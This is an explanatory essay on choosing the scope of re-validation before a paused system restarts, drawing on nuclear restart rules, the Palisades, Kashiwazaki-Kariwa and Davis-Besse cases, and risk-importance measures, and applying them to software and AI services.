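# Choosing What to Re-Validate When a Paused Software System Restarts

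## What re-validation after a pause is, and why its scope must be chosen

Re-validation means checking, before a stopped operation resumes, whether a system still does what safety requires in the conditions it will meet. Nuclear operators do it after a shutdown, airlines after a grounding, and hospitals after pulling a faulty device from use. Software companies face the same task when they restore a service they switched off, as do AI developers when they resume a halted training run. In each case, someone has to set the scope of the re-validation by deciding which systems to check again and how thoroughly. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear regulators, who have written unusually detailed rules for re-validation.

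### Stopping, restarting and checking again

A suspension is a stop that allows for a later return to operation, and a restart is that return, in one step or in stages. The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees nuclear sites that fall outside the licensing system for commercial power stations, and it has its own rules for restarting them. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) defines a restart as the resumption of "program work", meaning the work that the facility exists to do. Repairs and upkeep do not count, so a site can be shut down while staff are still maintaining it. A single activity can also stop while the rest of the building keeps operating, and restarting that activity may need a separate review.

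In DOE's terms, an idle plant is not in a shutdown condition if its safety equipment has stayed in working order under regular maintenance, its staff have kept up their training, its procedures are current, controls on changes to the plant are in force, and managers are tracking and compensating for any known gaps. The reasoning seems to be that idleness itself does little harm, and that the danger comes from safeguards lapsing while the plant is idle.

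Engineers usually separate validation from verification. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, for example that a pump delivers the flow on its data sheet or that a program returns the values in its test file. Validation checks that the system does the job people need done, in the place where they need it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation because the specification was wrong or because the surroundings have changed, as they can during a pause. The distinction is looser in nuclear documents. DOE calls its whole process "verification of readiness", though much of it consists of watching crews run drills and demonstrations, which is closer to validation.

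Re-validation also differs from first approval. The *Glossary of terms* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines commissioning as bringing systems into operation and verifying that they meet design and performance requirements. Unlike a system being commissioned, a restarting system has an operating record, sometimes covering decades, and re-validation must establish how much of that record still applies. DOE puts new facilities and many restarts through the same review process with the same list of topics, so their reviews differ mainly in scope.

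The scope of a re-validation includes its breadth, which is the set of items to check, and its depth, which is how thoroughly to check each one. DOE's *Planning and Conduct of Operational Readiness Reviews* (2000), a standard that DOE has since replaced, describes depth as ranging from a simple records review to a detailed assessment of all the records, references, people and physical spaces involved. Under that standard, depth can vary between items in the same review and depends on the circumstances of the shutdown, the size of the hazard and the complexity of the operation.

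The items can cover more than machines. The current order's fourteen "core requirements", two of which are for the department's own staff, include training, fire protection and operating procedures. Checking only the equipment would not show whether the crew had forgotten how to run it.

### Systems, functions and risk

Nuclear engineers call the physical plant "structures, systems and components". The containment building is a structure, the emergency cooling circuit is a system, and a valve in that circuit is a component. *Safety Classification of Structures Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a safety function as what must be accomplished for safety. Removing heat from the fuel is one example. Several systems may share a function, and one system may serve several functions, so reviewing by system and reviewing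 by function can produce different lists.

Engineers compare how much systems matter by using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the combinations of failures leading to harm and estimates how often each occurs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, describes the method in a short public account, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as NRC's example of a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the core. An event tree then branches at each system that has to respond, according to whether it works or fails. Operators' actions also affect the outcome. For each system, a fault tree sets out the ways it could fail. Every path through the event tree is an accident sequence, which may end in safe recovery or in damage to the core.

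The analyst estimates a yearly frequency for each damaging sequence and adds them up:

CDF = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The total is the core damage frequency (CDF). In an invented example with two sequences, the first is a pipe break that happens once in 1,000 years, followed by emergency cooling that fails to respond one time in 100, which gives 0.00001 accidents a year. The second is a loss of grid power that happens once in 20 years, followed by backups that fail one time in 10,000, which gives 0.000005. The CDF is then 0.000015 a year, or roughly one accident in 67,000 years. If the emergency cooling deteriorates during a long stop and then fails one time in ten, the CDF rises to 0.000105, seven times as high, even though nothing else in the plant has changed.

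CDF covers only damage to the fuel. Further levels of PRA cover the release of radioactivity and then the harm outside the plant. CDF also describes a reactor in a particular state, as NRC's *Core damage frequency* ties the definition to "the way a reactor is designed and operated". A plant that has stood idle, with new staff and altered equipment, may no longer match the one the analysts modelled, and anyone using an old PRA to decide what to check has to allow for that.

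### Two ways to choose badly

Whoever sets the scope can leave out a system that matters or include so much that nobody checks any of it well.

Another invented example illustrates the second error. A plant has 80 systems, and the review team has 40 working days. A full functional test takes four days, and reading a system's records takes half a day. The team can read the records of all 80 systems, or fully test ten. It can also fully test five and read the records of another 40 in the same time, leaving 35 unchecked. A valve that sticks only under pressure will be missed if the team only reads records, even though that plan looks the most complete, because the records don't include the fault.

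Real reviews are similarly short of time. DOE's normal timetable gives its review team a week for documents, a week on site for interviews and performance reviews, and a week to write the report. Contractors must finish their own testing beforehand or put approved stopgaps in place, so the team's review is not the only safeguard. Still, the team may have to cover a dozen or more core requirements in its one week on site.

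A missing system is also easier to detect than a shallow check. A reader who knows the plant can spot the omission if there is a full inventory to compare with the list. But if the record does not give the depth of each check, a system that an engineer ran at full load for a day looks the same as one whose file she glanced at. DOE's older standard addressed this by requiring the review team to write the intended depth in its plan.

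### Only what failed, or everything

For serious cases, the NRC fairly directly rules out the option that takes the least work, which is to repair and re-test only what caused the stop. Its *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) covers reactors that shut down over major performance problems or events. An oversight panel keeps a checklist of issues to settle before restart, and the first version has to be broad enough to include "extent of condition", a search for the same fault in other places where it could exist. For example, if a mechanic fitted a bad seal to one pump, somebody should find out where the other seals from the same box were used.

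The panel can also take on problems unrelated to the shutdown. The NRC grades inspection findings by risk, from Green (lowest) through White and Yellow to Red (highest), and any finding of White or worse qualifies for the checklist. People tend to find problems during a long shutdown because they open cabinets and read old files. Checking only what failed is possible only if somebody already knows what failed. When NRC managers decide whether a plant needs this kind of oversight, they consider, among other things, how much the operator still has to discover.

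Checking everything generally takes more people than anyone has, though it may well be right for a small and very dangerous operation. The NRC expects a single plant under the panel process to need significantly more resources than a normal one, probably affecting all four NRC regions, and it warns managers not to let this harm the inspection of other plants. Inspecting a low-risk system at that plant takes inspectors away from work elsewhere.

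Under NRC's *Lightwater Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (2024), inspectors work from samples even when the owner had closed the reactor permanently before deciding to restart it. Such a reactor ought to be the best case for checking everything, because the owner has usually already rewritten the safety documents for a permanently closed plant and modified equipment that used to be active. The inspectors are to choose the samples by risk, considering what the owner changed, the restoration of the operating licence, and any significant matters left over from before the closure.

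NRC's inspectors sample the owner's work, but the owner remains responsible for completing everything the restart requires. NRC's sampling therefore does not show that an operator may skip checking most of its own plant. However, operators also run short of time, and DOE lets the contractors who run its sites fit the scope of a review to the case, which it calls a graded approach.

DOE's version of that approach is a compromise. Every core requirement is in scope unless the contractor documents and justifies leaving it out, and the depth of review varies with the complexity of the restart. This looks like a better default than either simple rule because the contractor must at least record a reason for each omission. DOE also requires the contractor to resolve only some findings before the start, while longer-term ones can wait under an approved plan. NRC's panel can likewise defer an issue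 until after restart if it records why.

### Where software is different

All of this depends on a reviewer being able to tell where one system ends and the next begins. That is often the hard part in software, and explaining why requires a few terms.

A dependency is anything a program needs to work, such as a code library, a database or another company's service. A program's configuration is the settings that control its behavior without changing its code, such as a spending limit or a server's address. Nuclear engineers use "configuration" more broadly. Their configuration management means keeping the plant and its documents consistent with each other as people make changes.

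A current AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, one way of training, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards some of the results, and the training program shifts the weights towards behaviour that scored well. Inference means using the model to produce an output, and it normally doesn't change the weights. With tool use, that output sets off actions in other software, such as running a program, searching the web or sending a payment. A developer can stop training and leave inference running, or permit inference without tools, much as one process can stop in a nuclear building that stays open. A workload is a single training, evaluation or usage job on the developer's computers.

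Two engineers who disagree about where a pump ends can look at its casing and its drawing, but an AI service has no drawing to settle the question. Suppose a shop uses an AI service to handle refunds. The service consists of a model, a prompt (the standing instructions that its owner gives the model), retrieved data such as the returns policy, a permission service that decides which payments go through, and a vendor's update schedule. The shop suspends the service for a month, then runs the model on 500 old cases and gets the same answers as before. During that month, the vendor of the permission service changed a default, and the cap on refunds no longer applies. The test was sound, but it did not cover the one thing that had changed. Whether the shop left a system out or checked the right system too lightly depends on whether the permission service was part of "the system" to begin with.

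The contrast between pumps and software has limits. A pump needs electricity and a control signal, and many pump problems start outside the casing. DOE requires its contractors to describe the physical and administrative boundaries of each review, which would be unnecessary if those boundaries were always obvious. But a pump's connections mostly stay the same until someone physically changes them, whereas a software service can change overnight because of an update at a company its owner barely knows.

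The choice of scope depends first on why the operation stopped and what changed while it was idle, then on how much each system contributes to total risk and what it does for safety. For software, someone must also determine where each system ends and which assumptions and shared functions cross that boundary. The last criterion is whether an independent party has tested the chosen scope.

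## How the cause and length of the stoppage set the scope

An item goes on the re-validation list because it caused the stoppage, because it changed during the stoppage, or because it decayed or went unused. Suppose a plant stops because a cooling pump leaked. The list would include the pump, a control panel that electricians rewired in the third month, and a backup generator that nobody has started since the first day.

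Reviewers find these items in different ways. Investigators look for the cause, then carry out an extent-of-condition review. Work records show the alterations, if people kept them. Decay, such as hardened grease or an operator forgetting a procedure, goes unrecorded, so a reviewer has to go through the full inventory and check when each item last ran.

The length of the stop matters most for decay. Reliability engineers often assume that a standby machine has the same small chance of failing in every hour that it sits idle. If that hourly rate is λ and somebody last tested the machine t hours ago, the probability that it has already failed without anyone noticing is

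P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For a hypothetical generator with a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, P is about 0.7% just before each test if the crew tests it monthly, and about 30% after four years without a test. The formula is crude, because corrosion can speed up over time and careful storage can slow it down. Still, a reviewer could reasonably skip this generator after a week's stop, but would be reckless to skip it after four years.

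### Three NRC procedures for three kinds of stoppage

NRC has separate chapters of its inspection manual for different stoppages, and they differ mainly in where NRC expects to find trouble.

Chapter 0350, the panel process for serious performance problems and events, starts from the cause of the shutdown. NRC sorts operating plants into five columns by performance. It considers using Chapter 0350 for plants in the fourth column and requires it for those in the fifth. A significant event or an NRC order that keeps a plant shut can also lead to the process. NRC used it at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

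NRC gives its oversight panel seven grounds for adding an issue to the chapter's restart checklist. Four are a risk rating of White or worse, a cited violation of the plant's licence or the regulations, a licensing change that the owner needs before restart, and any corrective action that NRC has made a condition of restart. The other three concern how the owner runs the plant. An issue qualifies if the owner can no longer keep the plant within its approved design, if NRC doubts that the owner can or will operate without undue risk, or if managers have let serious old problems come back.

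A plant that stopped over one broken valve may therefore have to show that its managers investigate faults properly. The owner also has to commission an outside evaluation of its safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that determine whether staff report and fix problems, and the panel assesses the result. If weak management let the valve fail, the same managers also ran every other system in the plant, so that cause justifies a much wider search than a one-off manufacturing defect would.

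Long stops can also happen at well-run plants. NRC's Chapter 0375, *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025), covers shutdowns of six months or more "for reasons not related to performance", such as an unexpected design fault. Before 2011, NRC staff used parts of Chapter 0350 and some informal guidance for these cases, which unfairly gave the plants a bad name. NRC then wrote a separate chapter, numbered 0351. It revised the chapter in 2015, after steam generator tubes were damaged at San Onofre in California, and renumbered it 0375 because people still associated 0351 with 0350. If a similar chapter number was enough to carry the stigma, owners probably have a strong interest in having a stop classed as technical, which is a reason for the regulator to make that judgement itself.

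Chapter 0375 is much less demanding. NRC's regional managers can decide not to apply it at all, the panel is optional, and the ordinary assessment of the plant continues. Inspectors look at the cause of the stop and then consider what may have lapsed with time. Operators may be out of practice, especially at a single-reactor site, where they have no running reactor to practise on. A site with two reactors can rotate its crews through the one that is still running. Staff may also not have added manufacturers' latest equipment bulletins to their procedures if the plant did not need that equipment during the shutdown.

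NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (2025), the current version of Chapter 2562, applies when an owner has permanently closed a reactor and then decides to restart it. Once the owner certifies that it has ended operations and removed the fuel, its licence no longer allows it to run the reactor or put fuel back in the vessel. To restart, the owner needs an exemption from that rule and has to restore its operating documents while inspectors examine the plant.

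A restart panel coordinates the licensing and the inspections. Senior managers from reactor oversight, reactor licensing and the regional office chair it, and the other members cover security, emergency preparedness, decommissioning, finance and law. The panel's issues list has no set criteria like those in Chapter 0350. It includes any item that the regional office and the panel believe the owner must resolve before the plant becomes operational again.

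The inspection areas in Chapter 2562 show that the original cause matters little by then. Inspectors check whether the owner has properly restored the plant's systems. They also review operator licensing, including whether the training simulator still matches the plant, as well as staffing, fire protection, security, major modifications, and work that the previous owner left unfinished because the plant was closing.

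| | Chapter 0350 | Chapter 0375 | Chapter 2562 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of stop | Serious performance problems or a serious event | Six months or longer, for other reasons | Permanent closure, later reversed |
| Panel | Always | Optional | Normally |
| What the owner must settle first | Checklist issues that meet any of seven criteria | Risk-significant issues tied to the cause, where NRC sets up a panel | Issues that the region and the panel think necessary |
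| Main source of items | The cause, including management | The cause, plus skills and information that lapsed | Changes and lapses across the whole plant |
| NRC's decision | Regional administrator approves restart, with agreement from headquarters | Approval only if the case requires it | NRC restores the authority to operate and assesses readiness |

During any long stop, NRC also loses some of its own measurements. It treats one routine indicator, the count of unplanned emergency shutdowns, as invalid until the reactor has run for 2,400 hours (100 days) within the previous four quarters. NRC expects a restarted plant to need about two quarters to reach that total. Another indicator, which tracks the performance of important safety systems, needs at least four quarters of new data. NRC tells staff to consider extra inspections to fill the gaps. No scope can fully fill them before restart,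 because some of the evidence can only come from a running plant.

### Palisades

Palisades, a nuclear plant in Michigan that began commercial operation in 1971, would be the first in the US to run again after its owner had slated it for decommissioning. Entergy closed it in May 2022, removed the reactor's fuel within weeks, and passed the plant to Holtec International for dismantling. Holtec soon decided to restart it instead. No accident had closed the plant, so checking only what caused the shutdown would have left almost nothing to check.

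The NRC wrote Chapter 2562 for Palisades in April 2024 but made it usable for other plants. Philip McKenna, a former co-chair of the restart panel, recalled a senior colleague's advice to keep it "generic enough" (Nuclear News, *RIC session addresses reactor restarts—and lessons learned at Palisades*, 2026). The NRC returned Palisades to its normal oversight programme in August 2025, well before the reactor had any fuel in it. By March 2026, its inspectors had spent more than 5,400 hours on direct inspection, a bit over two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

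The steam generators were among the most important items. In this type of reactor, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes in each steam generator and boils a separate supply of water outside them, so a cracked tube can let radioactive water escape from the reactor circuit. Holtec reinforced tubes in both steam generators and cleared out corrosive deposits, according to Free Times' *Palisades Nuclear Plant Begins Fuel Loading as Holtec Pursues Historic Restart* (2026). Owners do not usually reinforce sound tubes, so the inspections presumably found damage that Holtec was unwilling to leave unrepaired. The repairs do not show how much of that damage happened during the shutdown and how much during the previous fifty years.

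An owner may well inspect its steam generator tubes before it formally decides to seek a restart, since bad results could end the project. Under Chapter 2562, the NRC's regional administrator can send inspectors to watch such work early, because the owner may not repeat it. If the NRC waited for the formal announcement, it could miss the best evidence about one of the plant's most critical parts.

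The state of such parts also depends on how the owner treated them while the plant was idle. *Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), an article in the Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal*, describes "wet layup", which means keeping a system full of water and controlling the water's chemistry to slow corrosion. Careful wet layup has kept reactors' steam-generating systems in good condition for more than ten years. An owner who expects to scrap the plant has little reason to pay for it. Ten years of good storage may therefore do less harm than two years of neglect, and a reviewer who knows only how long the plant was stopped could get the scope badly wrong.

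EPRI similarly says that good records are evidence of a component's condition and can reduce how much inspection it needs. It adds that informal knowledge of the plant is much harder to rebuild once the people who had it have left.

A list that covered only the cause of the stoppage, the changes and the decay during the pause would leave out the embrittlement of an aging reactor vessel. Jason Kozal, a co-chair of the restart panel, said that members of the public always ask about embrittlement at Palisades. Running the reactor exposes the vessel's steel to neutrons, which make it more brittle over the years. This damage did not cause the stop, and the idle years added little or nothing to it. NRC partly closes the gap by telling inspectors to consider significant matters from before the closure. A simpler review that looked only at what had changed since the stop, as a software team might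 run, would miss old problems altogether.

Holtec is restarting the Palisades nuclear plant in stages. By early July 2026 it had finished the last major projects and moved on to routine maintenance, testing and readiness work, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). Fuel loading began on 31 August. A Holtec spokesman said the plant would then pass through a series of defined conditions, with systems gradually returning to service, as WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) reported.

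Three weeks later, Holtec announced that it had paused the loading because a fuel assembly had tilted after the crew placed it and released the machine's grip. Engineers designed and built a tool in two weeks to retrieve it. The tilt may have been unrelated to the long gap since the plant last loaded fuel, but a paper review of the loading procedure probably would not have exposed it.

The Palisades plant was in cold shutdown on 30 November 2026, with all 204 fuel assemblies in place and the lid back on the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). In cold shutdown, the cooling water is at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. Holtec still had to finish some work and test the control and safety systems. It then planned to bring the water up to normal temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction, connect the generator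 to the grid and raise power gradually.

A month earlier, US energy secretary Chris Wright had said the plant could restart by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). That forecast proved too optimistic. Holtec has a contract to start generating power by March 2027, so it is under some time pressure to finish the remaining tests. Opponents, including the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan, question whether the plant can restart safely.

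The stages also determine which checks are possible. A crew can inspect a valve while the plant is cold and empty, but can test how it behaves at full pressure only after heating the system. The scope therefore needs to list the checks in order, leaving some until the plant reaches the condition they require.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

On 21 January 2026, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owns the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, restarted unit 6 of its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Niigata, Japan. The unit had been idle for 13 years and 10 months. Operators start a reactor by slowly withdrawing its control rods, which hold back the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons.

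On 17 January, an alarm failed to sound during a control rod test. TEPCO blamed a wrong alarm setting and delayed the restart by a day, according to *14년 만에 재가동한 일본 ‘세계 최대 원전’, 하루 만에 멈췄다* in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The re-validation worked as intended, since the test exposed the fault while the reactor was still off.

TEPCO began withdrawing the rods just after 7 p.m. on 21 January. At 12:28 a.m. on 22 January, another alarm sounded and the operators stopped. Staff replaced electronic parts in the equipment that controls the rods, but the problem persisted, as The Japan News' *TEPCO Halts Control Rod Removal at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026) reported. By then the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. TEPCO expected finding the cause to take time and decided to shut the reactor down, according to News On Japan's *Nuclear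 Reactor Halted After Control Rod Trouble*. There was no radiation leak. By June the plant was operating again, as Yamaguchi reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*.

This case is limited evidence that some faults come to light only in operation. A fault appeared within hours of a restart even though TEPCO had tested the rod equipment days before, but TEPCO did not yet know the cause when it stopped the reactor. It could have been an ageing part, a recent change or another bad setting, and a better test on a cold reactor might have caught some of these. The case is stronger evidence for restarting slowly and agreeing beforehand on what will make the crew stop, because the operators stopped when the alarm sounded and a fault of unknown size did no reported harm.

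The long gap had also affected the crew. By TEPCO's count, about 60% of the operators for units 6 and 7 had never run a reactor. A workforce partly turns over in 14 years, and the newcomers may have trained well on simulators but have no operating experience to refresh. The restart is closer to a first start for them, so the review should test them as first-time operators.

### Does software age?

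A program that has sat on a disk for ten years is normally unchanged, and an engineer can confirm this in seconds with a checksum, a short value computed from a file that will almost certainly differ if the file does. No equivalent check exists for a pump. Programmers sometimes say that software does not age, and in this narrow sense they are right. On this view, if the code was safe before the pause and the checksum matches, only the fault that caused the stop needs re-validating.

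A program's settings, the other software it calls, the data it receives and the date can all change while its code stays the same.

Suppose the shop in the earlier refund example had suspended its AI service for a year instead of a month. The model and its prompt have not changed, but the service's certificate, a file that proves its identity to the payment system, has expired. Several code libraries have new versions, which the service will install when it starts. The shop now also sells electrical goods, so customers send requests unlike the old test cases. The two employees who used to spot odd refunds have moved to other jobs.

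Most of this would be familiar to a nuclear inspector. The expired certificate is a lapse, much like a safety inspection that has run out. The departed employees are like operators out of practice, and a company that runs several similar services can rotate its staff between them, as a two-reactor site does. New library versions are alterations made by people outside the shop, so the shop's own change log could be empty even though half of its software is different. That makes the log much weaker evidence than a nuclear plant's work records. The electrical goods are harder to classify, since the service's job changed without anyone altering the service.

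These changes also differ in how easy their failures are to notice. An expired certificate usually breaks the connection, and somebody notices within minutes. A model that applies clothing rules to a faulty kettle gives a fluent, plausible answer and approves the wrong refund, which is easy to miss. If the reviewers have only a few days, they should spend most of that time on the failures that are hard to notice, because a cautious restart will probably reveal the obvious ones. An expired certificate can also go unnoticed if an engineer set the service to continue when it cannot verify a connection.

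The shop could store the whole service, with the exact version of every library, and restore that copy a year later. This is roughly the software equivalent of wet layup, and it prevents new library versions from being introduced unnoticed. But certificates still expire, and outside services and the data customers send can still change. The stored copy also lacks every security fix that its suppliers issued during the year, just as idle nuclear equipment can miss a manufacturer's bulletin. The shop then has to choose between running old software with known vulnerabilities and installing a year's worth of updates at once.

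The formula for the idle generator gives a rough estimate of how quickly those updates accumulate. Suppose the service uses 60 libraries, and each gets a new version at random, about once every six months. After a one-month pause, about nine will have changed, few enough for an engineer to review each one properly. After a year, about 52 will have changed, so checking whatever changed means checking nearly everything. The shop then needs another way to decide whether a library gets a minute of testing or a day.

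## Ranking systems by their contribution to risk

Nuclear engineers commonly rank systems by their contribution to total risk to decide how thoroughly to check each one. They take the ranking from a PRA and use two measures, which can put the same system at opposite ends of the list.

### Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth

To measure a system's risk significance, an analyst calculates the total risk three times. With every system at its normal chance of failure, the total is R. If the system in question never fails, the total drops to R₀, and if it is certain to fail, the total rises to R₁. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) are then

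FV = (R − R₀) / R

RAW = R₁ / R

An FV of 0.05 means that 5% of the total risk comes from failure combinations that include the system. A RAW of 5 means that the total risk would be five times as high if the system were certain to fail.

Suppose harm occurs if systems A and B both fail, or if system C fails by itself. A fails with a probability of 0.02, B with 0.05 and C with 0.00001. If the failures are independent, the total risk is

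R = (0.02 × 0.05) + 0.00001 = 0.00101

This sum slightly double-counts the case in which all three fail together, but the error is far too small to matter.

| System | Chance of failure | Total risk if it never fails | Total risk if it is certain to fail | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.05001 | 0.99 | 49.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.02001 | 0.99 | 19.8 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0099 | 990 |

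A team that reviews only systems with an FV above 1% would leave out C, whose FV is 0.99%. C contributes little to the total risk because it almost never fails. But no other system backs it up, so harm would be certain if it failed.

Plants therefore usually apply a threshold to each measure. NEI 00-04, a guideline from the US nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, uses an FV threshold of 0.005. The usual RAW threshold for a single component is 2, which means that the total risk would double if the component were certain to fail. The guideline uses a RAW threshold of 20 for common-cause failures, because losing several components together generally raises the risk more than losing one. An item that exceeds either threshold becomes a candidate for the "safety-significant" category. If an item falls below both, analysts vary their assumptions to see whether it stays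 below them.

C exceeds both thresholds. If C were ten times more reliable, its FV would fall to about 0.001 but its RAW would stay near 1,000, so it would stay on the list only because of its RAW.

For a restart, it also helps to know how much the risk grows if a system has deteriorated during the stop. If its chance of failure is now k times what the analysts assumed, the total risk grows by a factor of

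1 + FV × (k − 1)

If A's chance of failure doubles, the total risk almost doubles. C's chance of failure would have to rise about a hundredfold to have the same effect. A few idle years may well double a pump's chance of failure, and FV is a good guide to that sort of decline. But a mechanic can also leave a valve shut after maintenance, which raises the chance of failure to 1, and RAW measures the effect of that. So A probably needs a thorough test of its condition, while C may need only a short check that it is connected and switched on.

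Repairs can also make a ranking outdated. If the crew overhauls A and cuts its chance of failure to 0.002, the total risk falls to 0.00011, and C's FV rises from 1% to 9% even though nobody has touched C. A team that ranks its systems before a long programme of repairs should probably rank them again afterwards.

### The three reviews at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, used FV to choose systems for review after it found the acid damage to its reactor vessel in March 2002. The plant restarted in 2004, after two years of oversight under NRC's Chapter 0350. NRC (2003) described the three programmes FirstEnergy used to begin reviewing its systems in an inspection report. The company explained them at a public meeting on 23 December 2002, and NRC's *Report of Proceedings* (2002) is the transcript.

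The operational readiness review was the quickest. The engineer in charge of each system told the plant manager about known problems, some of which had gone unaddressed for years. FirstEnergy then overhauled breakers in the switchyard and replaced 14 power supplies, among other work.

The system health readiness reviews covered 31 of the plant's 36 risk-significant systems. Teams inspected the equipment in person and examined its tests, maintenance and modifications. They reviewed modifications back to 1990 because staff proposed inspection openings in the structure above the reactor vessel's lid that year, and the plant postponed the work. They reviewed repair orders back to 1995, when some managers moved to another FirstEnergy plant. The reviews did not examine the original design calculations.

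The latent issues reviews did examine them, along with much else. Teams of roughly 8 to 15 people spent several months checking 31 aspects of each of five systems: reactor coolant, service water, component cooling water, auxiliary feedwater (a backup supply for the steam generators) and the emergency diesel generators. FirstEnergy chose some for their connection with the damage, some because of earlier quality audits, and some for their importance to safety. Auxiliary feedwater was the only system for which the reviews found reasonable assurance that it could do its job, and even there the team listed problems to resolve before restart.

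At the December meeting, the company's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said that none of its reviews had found a system unable to function. That is hard to reconcile with the five in-depth reviews. One explanation is that FirstEnergy treated the findings as open questions. It had told reviewers to write down questions without spending long on the answers, and they had produced more than 1,200 reports. Some of the alarming ones had simple answers. In one case, a team expected a pipe to flood a room because it had misread a drawing, but the pipe did not go to that room.

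To sort the reports, FirstEnergy assumed that each was true as written and asked whether it could affect the plant's accident analysis. About 8% of the discrepancies were potentially safety-significant, and most of those concerned design calculations. Engineers grouped the 40 most serious reports into 26 issues and had answered about a third of those issues by the December meeting.

The company also pointed out that its checks had found errors only about 3% of the time. Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel, replied that this figure meant little by itself, because the result was very good if none of the errors affected a system's ability to work and very bad if all of them did.

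### How FirstEnergy used FV to widen the scope

The calculation errors made an extent-of-condition review necessary, since engineers had probably made similar errors in systems that the five in-depth reviews had not covered. Repeating those reviews for every safety system would have taken far too long, so FirstEnergy ranked the systems by FV and kept those above 1% for review.

Fifteen systems passed, and their failures together accounted for more than 99% of the core damage frequency. Five had already had in-depth reviews, and the other ten went into a new programme, the Safety Function Validation Project.

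The project was narrower than the in-depth reviews. For each safety function, a team looked for a calculation or a test that showed the system could perform it. When an NRC inspector, Martin Farber, asked why the company would not check the other aspects, managers said that the first reviews had suggested the problems were in calculations. They had also checked whether the new method would have caught the serious issues they already knew about, and it would have caught most of them. One exception was a doubt about whether operators could act quickly enough in an accident. This was a sensible test of the scope and took little effort, but it could not show whether the method would catch kinds of faults that nobody had yet found.

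Grobe asked whether the ranking depended on all the other systems working properly. He gave the example of the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically and was not among the fifteen. If accident conditions disabled its parts, the reactor might not shut down, and the importance of the other systems would change.

The reactor protection system probably resembles C in the earlier example, with a small FV because the model treats it as very reliable. Its rank depends on that assumption, but the reviews had just given FirstEnergy reason to doubt whether its systems matched their designs. The company said it would catch such a fault in separate reviews of five topics that affect many systems: flooding, earthquakes, fire, breaks in high-energy pipes, and whether equipment can survive accident conditions. That answer is good as long as the fault falls under one of those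 topics.

### What the ten reviews found

The project judged that four of the ten systems could perform their safety functions. They were main steam, the steam generators, high pressure injection, and the safety features actuation system, which starts emergency equipment automatically.

Three could not, although the shortfalls differed in seriousness. The ventilation for the emergency cooling pumps fell short because several figures in its heat calculations were doubtful. A control system that responds to broken steam and feedwater pipes had a setting that might not trigger it at the required pressure difference, and nobody could find the basis for the required value. The decay heat removal system fell short only on a backup method for stopping boron from building up in the reactor core, a shortfall that NRC's inspectors did not consider significant.

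The project could not reach a conclusion about the other three, which were all parts of the plant's electrical distribution. FirstEnergy already knew of problems with them, many in the software that calculated electrical loads, and planned to resolve the matter by moving the calculations to a newer program.

The favourable verdict on high pressure injection turned out to be wrong. After a large pipe break, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and the system's pumps send it back to the reactor. Two months earlier, staff had raised the concern that these pumps could not handle the debris in that water. After the project issued its report, the company concluded that the system could not return the water to the reactor as required and that the pumps needed modifying or replacing.

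NRC's inspectors asked how the project had missed the problem with the pumps. Members of the company's panel of senior engineers, which oversaw the project, remembered discussing the pumps and deciding to leave them out. Other staff were already evaluating the problem but had not reached a conclusion, and the panel saw the project as a search for further calculation and testing errors. The inspectors accepted this explanation, noting that FirstEnergy had a technical justification for the scope and had known about the problem and considered it before excluding it.

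That seems fair as a judgement of how the project worked, because somebody was dealing with the pumps. But a manager who read only the project's report would have thought the system was ready. The project was also inconsistent. It withheld a verdict on the electrical systems because of problems that other staff were already working on, so high pressure injection should have had the same label.

The inspectors also had reason to trust the work because the teams were methodical and tended to include a component when they were unsure whether it belonged to a system. Still, Grobe had said at the December meeting that if the ten reviews found safety functions that the plant could not perform, NRC should look again at the systems left off the list. Three of the ten failed and a fourth failed later, which seems to meet his condition. The inspectors nonetheless found the original selection technically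 acceptable.

The containment system and the station blackout diesel, another backup generator, were outside the fifteen but also had serious faults. The inspectors examined their readiness reviews too, and neither system was ready for restart. The generator's starting mechanism had a design flaw, while containment had corrosion and boric acid residue. FirstEnergy found these problems because it had reviewed 31 systems broadly and used FV only to decide where to look harder. It might have missed them if it had used the 1% cut to decide which systems to review at all.

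### Searching for the same fault elsewhere

The station blackout diesel also gives an example of an extent-of-condition review. Its engine was essentially the same as those of the emergency diesel generators, so the inspectors asked whether the generators had the same flaw in the starting mechanism. FirstEnergy had already checked and had a correction under way.

The company did something similar after finding that a pipe in the service water pump room might break in an earthquake and flood the room. It planned to examine the piping in other pump rooms where a flood could do comparable damage. The company looked for an identical engine in the first case and similar rooms in the second, and neither search needed a PRA.

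FirstEnergy also looked for widespread faults by counting errors. It sorted the errors from the in-depth reviews and associated inspections by 31 topics and 13 common attributes, and flagged any category with more than 25 errors or an error rate above 5%. It identified 20 potentially widespread problems this way.

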